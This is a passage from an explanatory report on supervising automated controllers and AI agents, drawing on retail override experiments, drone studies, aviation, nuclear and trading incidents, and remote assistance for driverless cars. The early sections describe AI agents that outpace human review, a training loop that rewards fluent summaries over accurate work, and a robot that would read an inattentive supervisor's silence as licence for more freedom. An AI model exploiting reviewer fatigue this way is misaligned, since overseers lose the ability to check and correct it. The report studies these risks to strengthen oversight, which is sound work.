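Unlike the experiment's participants, who were not told after each case whether the AI had been right, an operator sees the consequences of a controller's decisions. If a controller removes servers that the site needs, the site slows down within minutes. Few controllers go from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 decisions, as the experiment's AI did. The 58% figure therefore can't be used to estimate what share of wrong decisions an operator would catch. But operators would probably lose faith in the same order as the participants, first in themselves and then in the machine, because an operator who has been told that the controller is excellent has the same reason for self-doubt.

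### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Bainbridge worried about people who had stopped controlling a plant. Mitchell and colleagues apply this concern to AI agents and take it further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say long use of these systems weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that people need to supervise them.

One argument is that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anybody can review them, so its user resorts to approving whatever looks plausible. The user then gets less practice at looking for evidence and solving problems, and gets worse at both. Companies may also treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve fluent summaries, training will favour fluent summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

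Evidence on why operators miss failures comes from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, and studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study at several hospitals that raised the possibility that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI.

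Much of this evidence concerns people who handed over a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to supervise. It supports Bainbridge's older point about lack of practice better than it supports the claim that overseeing itself does damage. Reduced brain connectivity during a task might also mean only that the task was easier. In the heart-sound experiment, unaided accuracy held steady over 40 cases while oversight was failing, so people can fail at supervising well before they lose any skill. A real test would follow operators for months and regularly measure their performance without the automation. Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment and describe the training loop as a potential one.

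Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. This difference is real, but it shows that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for a session that has gone on too long. A further objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that the law already requires oversight.

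In self-adaptive systems, the concern about training applies only when the controller learns from its operator. The delivery robot described earlier, which learned how often people overrode it, would have treated an inattentive supervisor's silence as approval and given itself more freedom. A controller with fixed rules does not learn from silence, although its operator can still get out of practice.

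### Which remedies work?

Researchers have proposed far more remedies than they have tested. The inventory by Mitchell and colleagues includes training, breaks, job design and friction in the interface, and it marks some items as new ideas. Few of the tests involved people supervising a controller.

**Judging before seeing the machine's answer** has the most direct evidence, but the results conflict. Earlier experiments found that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance, though Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike it, and it failed in the heart-sound experiment. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 suggests that judging first does help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that assessed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. HospiMedica's *New Study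 Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Clinicians did best when they saw its prediction without an explanation.

These results may be compatible. Deciding before they see the machine's answer gives people an independent judgment, but this doesn't help if they drop that judgment as soon as the machine disagrees. A company could record the first answer and send serious disagreements to a second person, which the heart-sound experiment did not try. With a human on the loop, operators can judge first only in drills or for decisions that wait, because the controller has normally acted before they have formed a view.

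**Varying the automation's reliability** improved failure detection in the 1993 experiments, but doing this to a live controller would make it worse for half of every shift. Bainbridge also warned that operators lose trust in a system whose failure rate is artificially raised. Planted errors, or "canaries", are a milder version. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using them to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, and giving those who miss them a break or retraining. On the web service, it would be safer to plant them in a replay of yesterday's traffic than among live decisions.

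In the 1993 study, people also detected failures very efficiently when they had no competing tasks. Because of the half-hour limit on attention, removing other tasks probably has to be combined with short turns at the screen. For example, an operator could watch closely for 20 minutes during a risky upgrade and rely on alarms for the rest of the day.

**Keeping people involved in decisions** has support from the 1995 experiment and, less securely, from the 2014 meta-analysis. It somewhat reduces routine performance, and an operator who makes every decision is no longer on the loop. Bainbridge's compromise was a short period of manual control in each shift. On the web service, at 25 decisions an hour, half an hour would give the operator about 12 decisions to practise on. This would preferably happen at a quiet time, with the controller ready to take over. Where manual control is too dangerous,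 she recommended simulators, which can teach general strategies for unfamiliar faults but can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

**Watching the operator's behaviour** can reveal a problem but does not fix it. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether people spend steadily less time on each review while approving just as much, or override less often as the work gets harder. A falling override rate could also mean the controller has improved, so it needs to be interpreted alongside the results of tests with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such records is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a review open while they do something else.

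Schlicker and colleagues instead conclude from their results that we should stop relying on one busy person to notice that a system is getting worse. Hospitals and manufacturers can use monitoring tools to search thousands of cases for shifts that no physician could see in ten. A web service could similarly compare the controller's predicted response times with those measured by an outside probe, and alert the operator when the gap has grown over the last 50 decisions. Monitoring would then handle detection, the part of the job people do worst, and the operator would decide how to respond. Someone would still have to test the alert occasionally, because it may not go off for months.

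## Do human overrides improve results in practice?

Some of the best measurements of overrides come from retail. Large retailers use software to decide which products each store should stock and how many to order, and staff can often change its decisions. Because the software makes thousands of similar decisions with measurable financial results, a company can block overrides in some cases and compare the profits. These decisions play out over weeks, so staff are under little time pressure, but like the operator of a web service, they must judge whether they have information the software lacks.

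### Field experiments in retail

At a chain of car-parts stores, software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could override it and keep them on the shelves. For 4,397 products, the chain followed the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of the affected stores and the merchants' decision in the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

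Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Following the software lost roughly three times as much on each growing product as it gained on each mature or declining one, but there were so few growing products that following it was still more profitable overall. The merchants' knowledge may have been worth more for growing products because the software had only a short sales history to learn from.

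A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result on average. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele compared products that the automation handled alone with products whose sales forecasts merchants could override. An inventory algorithm then used the corrected forecasts. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the overrides raised profitability by 4.92%.

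In the first experiment the merchants replaced the software's decision, whereas in the second they corrected one of its inputs and left the rest of the calculation alone. On the web service, an operator taking the second approach would tell the controller how many visitors to expect after the marketing email, rather than ordering servers by hand. This difference could explain why the overrides in the second experiment did better, but the two experiments also involved different decisions, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

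Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus the true demand) and $\eta$ the merchant's adjustment. Leaving aside any constant bias, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

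The adjustment adds its own variance, $\sigma_\eta^2$, so it helps only if $\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$ is below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$. Merchants must tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, without adjusting too far. If a forecast is 10 units too high, cutting it by 12 leaves an error of 2, but cutting it by 25 leaves an error of 15, which is worse than the original. A merchant with real private information can therefore still make forecasts less accurate. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors, for a net reduction of 1,769.

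The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the net gain in profit, and the top three-tenths accounted for 107%. The second figure exceeds 100% because overrides lost money on some other products, with statistically significant losses in two of the low-margin groups. Allowing overrides only on the top three-tenths would therefore have earned slightly more than allowing them on every product, and merchants would have had far fewer products to review. This calculation relies on hindsight, but gross margins from the year before the experiment would have been enough to identify these products in advance.

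The merchants did not make this distinction. Among established products, they overrode the forecast for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. They seem to have had useful knowledge but a poor sense of when it would help.

The same problem appears in another study of a car-parts retailer, which Choi, Forker and colleagues describe in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. A model recommended which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it. In the product category they studied, managers overrode 48% of recommendations. The researchers judged that 53% of all decisions were right, 38% were probably unwarranted overrides, and about 10% were cases where the manager didn't intervene when it might have helped. These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The remaining figures in the table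 come from subtraction.

| | Override probably justified | Override probably not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode | about 10% | 38% |
| Manager left the recommendation | 10% | about 43% |

In the notation of the expected-value rule, $h$ is about 10/20, or 50%, and $f$ is about 38/81, or 47%. On these figures, the managers were barely more likely to override a bad recommendation than a good one. Their overrides would break even only if the average gain from correcting a bad recommendation were nearly four times the average loss from spoiling a good one. The estimate is rough because the researchers had to infer which recommendations were bad, and because some of the 38% may be cases where the recommendation did need changing but the manager adjusted it in the wrong direction.

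Managers did better with new products and with parts whose demand was volatile, but they were only slightly more likely to override the model in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new product than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for a part with volatile demand. Pressure from store owners also affected the managers. The share of overrides that reduced the recommended stock was 7% at company-owned stores and 37% at independent stores, whose owners suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more parts. These reductions at independent stores made the decisions worse. Better information about demand would not have prevented them, because the managers were giving way to the owners.

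An override can also improve outcomes that the software doesn't measure. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations at five supermarkets where an automated system advised managers on what to order. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The analysis suggests that this improved on the system's advice, because the system did not account for in-store handling costs or the sales that better-stocked shelves could bring.

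The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, while goods stayed in stock for about as long. Herrmann recommends this kind of reconfiguration when people keep making the same intervention.

Pricing fits the same pattern. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports that prices set by a model usually earned more than prices set by salespeople because the model was consistent, but that human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

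### Operators who adjust an automated scheduler

Experiments with unmanned vehicles are closer to on-the-loop oversight, because the automation keeps acting while a person supervises it. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) simulated a mission with two search drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. They divided tasks among themselves and planned their own routes. The operator could add areas to search and accept or change each new plan the automation proposed.

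In ten-minute sessions, the system offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators who worked with the planner changed about 30% of its plans. The researchers compared them with one person who played an obedient operator by accepting every plan and never adding a search area.

| Measure | Active operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with plans every 120 seconds |
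| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The planner's design explains much of this. When searching, it planned only four waypoints ahead because the amount of calculation grew quickly with distance, so it could neglect a remote area where targets were likely to be. People noticed such areas easily. Tracking, by contrast, required fast calculations about several moving vehicles and targets at once, and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time.

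The 50% is a best case for human help, because the comparison includes only nine of the 31 participants. These nine consistently followed the instruction to review plans when prompted, and they performed significantly better than the other 22. The active operators also added search areas of their own, so changing the planner's proposals accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers describe the operators as on the loop, but each new plan waited for an operator's approval, so by Baum and Laux's test the operators were in the loop for that decision.

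In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that operators who ignored the planner's prompts and made rapid changes to the plan increased their own workload and reduced what the vehicles could achieve. Frequent prompting also hurt performance. In a follow-up, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 operators choose how often the system prompted them. Most changed the setting at some point but tended to stay close to the initial one, and performance was significantly worse when the initial setting was for frequent prompts.

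More intervention could also improve one result at the expense of another. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) found that operators who made more plan changes destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. An evaluation that counted only destroyed targets would therefore favor more intervention.

Operators can also change the planner's goals. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, gave one group a planner with fixed goals. A second group could choose a single goal, such as covering more area or saving fuel, and a third could choose any combination of goals. Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could combine goals had better situation awareness. They also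 rated their own performance highest, which is a reason to measure results rather than rely on operators' ratings of themselves.

When the instructions made finding targets the top priority, users of the single-goal version found more in the first five minutes than either of the other groups. But three of them broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target too early, and nobody in the other groups did. Single-goal users changed the goal an average of 28.3 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues suggest that so many changes left more room for mistakes, though poor training or design could also be responsible.

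They also describe an earlier study of drone planning with six participants. Plans scored best on mission time and target value when the interface did not let people change the planner's goals. When people could change the goals, they apparently weighed other concerns, including how much risk they would accept. An override can therefore look like a mistake because the score leaves out the operator's reason for it.

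Operators' trust in the scheduler also affected performance. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that frequent video-game players tended to trust it too much. Gamers whom the researchers had primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. In the 2012 comparison, the people who cooperated with the planner were also keener gamers than average. Together, the results favour operators who look at every proposal and are prepared to reject it.

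### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

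People who outperform the AI overall may also be better at recognising when to ignore it. That would explain why weaker judges do harm, because assessing the AI's answer before overriding it takes much the same knowledge as finding the answer. The result is discouraging for an operator on the loop, because companies usually automate a decision once the software makes it better than people do.

Still, in most of these experiments, a person decided every case after seeing an AI's advice. An operator who intervenes in 2% of decisions has far fewer chances to spoil a good one. The researchers also compared average performance, and an operator who is worse than the controller on average may be much better during a sensor fault. But overriding a controller is a decision, and human-AI combinations did relatively worse at making decisions than at creating content.

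The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. But the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, used newer models and also found little or no gain from choosing between people's answers and the models' answers.

### Three Mile Island: an override of emergency cooling

At a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

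The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started emergency pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut off one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The core overheated and was severely damaged.

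They cut it back because a gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and their training had taught them not to let that tank fill. They inferred that the reactor had plenty of water, but steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. A light on the control panel also suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it indicated only the command to close, not the valve's position.

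The automation had started the emergency pumps in response to pressure, while the operators relied on a different gauge. In this case, pressure was the better guide. The operators thought the system was full, which would explain the gauge they were watching but not the pressure reading that had triggered the pumps. The commission thought they should have recognised a leak, since the pressure kept falling even with the pumps running.

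The operators also needed to be almost certain before overriding the controller and stopping the pumps. Running the pumps unnecessarily might have damaged equipment, but stopping them wrongly could have destroyed the reactor.

### Qantas Flight 72: recovery from false commands

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying manually. The crew received warnings of both a stall and excessive speed, which made little sense together in level flight. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow by pushing the nose down, as they would to prevent a stall. Disconnecting the autopilot had not removed this danger because the captain's manual inputs still went through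 those computers.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), the captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick. The aircraft did not respond at first, then recovered. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew could not rule out a third, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

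The crew did not know why the computers were pushing the nose down, and did not need to, because they could tell from the aircraft's behaviour that the command was wrong and they knew how to return to level flight. But their intervention changed less than the usual accounts suggest, because the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds and threw people against the ceiling before anyone could have prevented it. The crew helped by regaining and keeping control, and by getting injured people to the ground quickly.

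The bureau found no other dive caused by this design flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. No pilot could have practised for it specifically, and a supervisor watching for it would almost certainly never have seen it in a whole career.

### Knight Capital: a repair that spread the fault

Before the market opened on August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its automatic order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an obsolete trading function, which was still on all the servers. When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending out orders because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete.

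According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Staff knew something was badly wrong and looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders then activated the obsolete function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

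Going back to the previous version is often a sensible response to trouble after an upgrade. Knight did so on the assumption that the new software was at fault, but the problem was that one server lacked it. Disconnecting the router would have required no such assumption. It would have interrupted Knight's legitimate business too, but that would have cost little compared with the $10 million a minute the firm was losing. Knight had received 97 automatic emails about the router before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

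### Reddit: an override that did not last

Reddit's 2016 outage, described earlier, followed a sound override. The engineers knew that the autoscaler was dangerous during the migration, so they switched it off. The package manager switched it back on, and the engineers didn't find out until the autoscaler had removed many healthy servers.

In its account of the incident, Reddit said it planned to limit how many servers the autoscaler could shut down at once, to disable the package manager properly during migrations, and to have two engineers work together on the risky parts. The shutdown limit would reduce the damage even if an override failed.

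### What field data and incident reports leave out

Simply comparing overridden decisions with the rest can be badly misleading. Suppose the web service is slow in 5% of ordinary hours. During network faults, it would be slow in 60% of hours without the operator, who reduces this to 40%. If the operator intervenes only during faults, the service will be slow in 40% of the hours with an intervention and 5% of the hours without one. The operator appears to make the service slow eight times as often, even though the interventions helped on average.

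Selection can also make overrides look more effective than they are. An operator who intervenes when a surge is at its worst will often see the site improve soon afterwards, because surges end by themselves.

The two experiments by Kesavan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing similar cases with and without the power to override. Neither Van Donselaar and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues had such a comparison, so their conclusions depend more on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. But even a good experiment's results depend on who took part. With only 24 merchants, a few very good or very bad ones could influence the average. None of the retail studies tests whether someone can respond to a fault in two minutes.

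Incident reports can show how an intervention works, because investigators can reconstruct what people saw, when they acted and how the machine responded, but they can't show how often interventions succeed. An operator who suspends a faulty autoscaler in time prevents the outage that would have led to a report. Needless overrides that cost a few dollars also go unreported, so the missing cases include mistakes as well as successes.

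The investigation of Flight 72 also covers a failure of the same type of air data unit on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. Airbus had by then told crews how to switch off a faulty unit. The crew did so, and the aircraft returned to Perth without a dive. It might not have dived even if the crew had left the unit on, because the same kind of failure had occurred on a flight in 2006 without causing a dive.

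### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

Retail experiments and accident investigations both suggest that disagreeing with the automation is a poor reason to override it unless the operator can point to something it has missed or got wrong. That conclusion deserves more weight because the two kinds of evidence have different limitations. The merchants helped most with products that had little sales history, the drone operators helped by finding areas beyond the planner's horizon, and the Qantas crew could see that the aircraft wasn't stalling. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a reading that seemed to contradict the automation but no good explanation for the falling pressure.

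These examples also suggest that the operator needs to understand what the override will do, as well as the problem. Merchants who corrected a forecast could rely on the algorithm to turn the corrected forecast into a sensible stocking decision. Knight's staff made a change whose effect depended on a fault they had not yet found. Pulling back on a sidestick was a familiar action with a predictable result, even though the pilots did not know why the aircraft was diving.

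The evidence differs on how readily people should intervene. In routine stocking decisions, staff overrode the software far too often, and limiting overrides to certain products would have raised profits. Such a rule isn't enough on its own, because some failures, like the one on Flight 72, haven't been listed in advance. A company could allow overrides of ordinary decisions only for the types where its own records show a benefit, and still let the operator stop the automation when its behaviour is plainly inconsistent with what the system is doing. Three Mile Island is a warning against extending that freedom to emergency protections, where stopping the automation may be the most dangerous thing an operator can do.

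## How many systems can one operator supervise, and what makes timely intervention possible?

Even an operator with good judgment and a working stop button has to reach the right system in time. This gets harder with each system added, and companies have a reason to add more because the same salary then covers more machines.

### Neglect tolerance and interaction time

Robotics researchers estimate how many systems one person can supervise from two quantities. Neglect tolerance ($NT$) is how long a system runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time ($IT$) is how long one intervention takes. The number of systems is

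$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a search drone flies well for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. In those 120 seconds, the operator can help six other drones and return to the first just as it needs help again, so one operator can supervise seven drones.

Interaction time has to include the time the operator needs to work out what a drone has been doing. If that takes another 20 seconds, the number of drones one operator can supervise falls to four. Doubling the neglect tolerance instead would raise the number to 13.

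Neglect tolerance is hard to measure for a controller that acts by default. The web service's controller flags 18 decisions a day, or one every 80 minutes, and each takes two minutes to review. By the formula, one operator could then supervise 40 such services. But the controller makes another three wrong decisions a day without flagging them, so a service may be running badly long before the next flag. The formula also assumes that an operator's attention never does harm, although a system with neglect benevolence can perform better if the operator leaves it alone for a while.

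### When requests arrive together

The operator could manage at most seven drones if they needed help strictly in turn. If a storm makes all seven need help at once, the average wait is 60 seconds and the last drone waits 120 seconds, the longest a drone can normally fly unattended.

Queues form even without a storm. The table below comes from a standard queueing model in which the times between requests and the times to handle them vary randomly (exponentially) around the same averages of 120 and 20 seconds.

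| Drones per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 69 seconds |

An operator supervising seven drones is idle 19% of the time, yet the average request waits 32 seconds. If the average wait must stay below 15 seconds, the operator can supervise only four drones. Adding three drones to the original seven to fill the idle time would more than double the wait.

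If two operators jointly supervise 14 drones and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls from 32 seconds to 22. The benefit is smaller if operators take longer to help drones they have not been following.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless car companies share work this way on a large scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

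Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty at all times work a combined 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they could spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride. The real average must be lower, but the staffing figures don't show by how much.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora, how often their remote staff intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none of them disclosed the rate. May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that comparisons could mislead because companies do not measure it in a standard way. A dated figure with a clear definition would have answered much of this objection. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can work out neglect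 tolerance, which is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without human attention.

Most remote staff advise the vehicle rather than drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists supply information when a truck requests it, such as at an unusual road closure, and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. May Mobility's staff have no access to the controls either. Tesla's staff can take over and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances but had never done so in its US on-road operations.

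An adviser has less authority than an operator on the loop. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, which protects passengers from a careless adviser but also prevents the adviser from overriding the car. Because the car usually starts the exchange, an adviser may never learn of a mistake that the car has not detected.

A federal investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after acting on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was allowed to reject the advice, but a car that needs advice because it cannot interpret a scene may be poorly equipped to detect that the advice is wrong.

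Markey asked in his letter how long a car waits for a person to start helping after it sends a request. His office's report gives only network delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. For Waymo, the delay was 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 to staff overseas. Research cited in the report suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. When staff only advise the car, their own response time matters far more than the network delay. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but about 180 metres in the ten seconds a person might spend understanding the scene.

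Remote advice is therefore too slow for most emergencies, and the cars need a safe fallback that works without it. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Several other companies' cars typically pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office points out that this works only if the car can find somewhere safe to stop by itself, which may be difficult in the confusing situation that made it request help.

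### Adding people to the MAPE-K loop

Drone Response, a research system for emergency work such as finding drowning victims, must coordinate several people with several drones. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal et al., 2022) uses it to show how each phase of the MAPE-K controller could take account of people. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers et al., 2024) develops the idea further.

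In human-machine teaming, people and machines request help from each other, based on the information each has about the situation and the other's abilities. The researchers present this as a step beyond having a human on the loop. In practice, the drones still act by default for most decisions, and the operator can override them. A few decisions require a person's approval, such as launching a replacement drone.

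Drone Response would monitor the operator as well as the drone and its surroundings, using a workload score that requires no heart-rate sensor or questionnaire. The score adds up the number of drones in the air, the alerts raised and the operator's delays in answering over a recent period. In the paper's example, each drone adds 4 points. Each alert adds 1, 2 or 3 points depending on its severity, and loses 30% of its value with each time step. Each time step of delay in answering adds 1 point.

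For example, an operator with four drones starts at 16 points. A serious alert now adds 3, a moderate one from three steps ago adds 0.7, and a reply that took five steps adds 5, for a total of 24.7. The researchers suggest 60 as a possible threshold for overload. Fifteen drones would reach that with no alerts, so the score depends heavily on the choice of weights. The researchers have not yet validated the score in studies with people. A slow reply may also come from a careful operator rather than an overloaded one.

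Operators can analyse the situation alongside the software, but they need current information. Drone Response continually updates its displays and keeps a history of what each drone has done. In one of the paper's examples, a drone detects fog, decides to fly lower and slower, and sends the operator a short explanation. The operator knows that a storm is coming, so they tell the drone to resume its original speed but stay at the lower altitude. This is a good override because it adds a fact the drone lacked and keeps the part of the decision that was right.

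The operator can also supply facts before a decision. For example, if the operator reports that the missing person is wearing a red shirt and blue jeans, the drones can add that description to their search.

During planning, the operator can change the mission's goals or take over a task, and the software can adapt its alerts to the operator. Essential alerts always appear, while the rest have priorities from 1 to 5 and appear only if the screen is below its alert limit. If the operator starts replying more slowly, the software could show fewer alerts, which might limit alarm fatigue. The operator can't respond to a hidden alert, so somebody has to check what the hidden alerts contained.

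In the execute phase, people and drones carry out their parts of the plan. The interface enables only the buttons that apply at that moment. For example, an operator cannot request live video from a drone that has switched off its cameras to save power on the way home. This reduces the chance that someone chooses an option that is no longer available. In an emergency, the operator can take direct control with a handheld radio controller.

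The shared knowledge changes too, because it now includes what people have told the drones and how much those people trust them. When the drones first began to reserve their own flight paths, the team wanted a message about every reservation and watched every flight. Once the team had validated the feature, the drones gained autonomy on that one task because of their record, and the messages appeared only when someone requested them.

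### Which decisions should trigger an alert?

Drone Response uses two measures to decide whether a drone should ask the operator for help with a possible sighting. Confidence is the probability that the software has classified an object correctly. Certainty reflects how reliable that estimate is, given blurred images or conditions unlike the training data. If confidence is low but certainty is high, the drone probably has a good view of something that isn't a person, so it continues searching. If both are low, it asks the operator for help.

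Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest setting all the thresholds low when drones are searching for a drowning victim, so that operators see more possible sightings. This works for the lowest confidence threshold, below which the drone ignores a detection. But lowering the certainty threshold could have the opposite effect. If the software counts fewer low-confidence detections as uncertain, the drone will dismiss more of them without consulting an operator.

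Low confidence is also a poor trigger when the software is confident but wrong. An alternative is to predict whether the whole mission is likely to fail. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues tried this in *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, using 1,000 simulated situations and an early version of their hospital-robot system. Their best classifier scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case it predicted almost certain failure, mainly because the patient was not following instructions.

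Alerts also need a rate limit. The drone researchers propose leaving at least ten seconds between requests about sightings so that the operator has time to respond. If the limit applied to each drone separately, five drones could produce a request every two seconds.

### What happens if nobody answers?

When a drone requests help with a sighting, it waits a set time for the operator to respond. If no response comes, the system logs the failure and returns the decision to the drone. In the paper's sample mission, the drone then starts tracking the possible victim by itself. Under the general rule for uncertain sightings, however, the drone acts only if the operator confirms in time.

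Tracking a floating log wastes a few minutes of searching, while ignoring a swimmer in trouble could be fatal. The designer should choose between the two fallbacks by comparing these losses, as an operator should when deciding whether to override. Whether a fallback is safe also depends on the location. Landing immediately is sensible over a field, but the researchers describe how glare from a river could confuse a drone's sensors and make it try to land in the water.

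The researchers also propose giving the drones more autonomy when the operator is overloaded. Above the workload threshold, a drone would stop waiting for answers and simply inform the operator of its decisions, which the operator could still override. This would shorten the queue. But fog or a storm can overload the operator by affecting every drone at once, and the drones' cameras are also least reliable in those conditions, so the drones would gain autonomy just as they became more likely to make mistakes. It would be safer to give them more autonomy only for actions that are easy to reverse, such as tracking a possible victim, and have them fall back to a cautious default action for the rest.

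### Transferring control and keeping it

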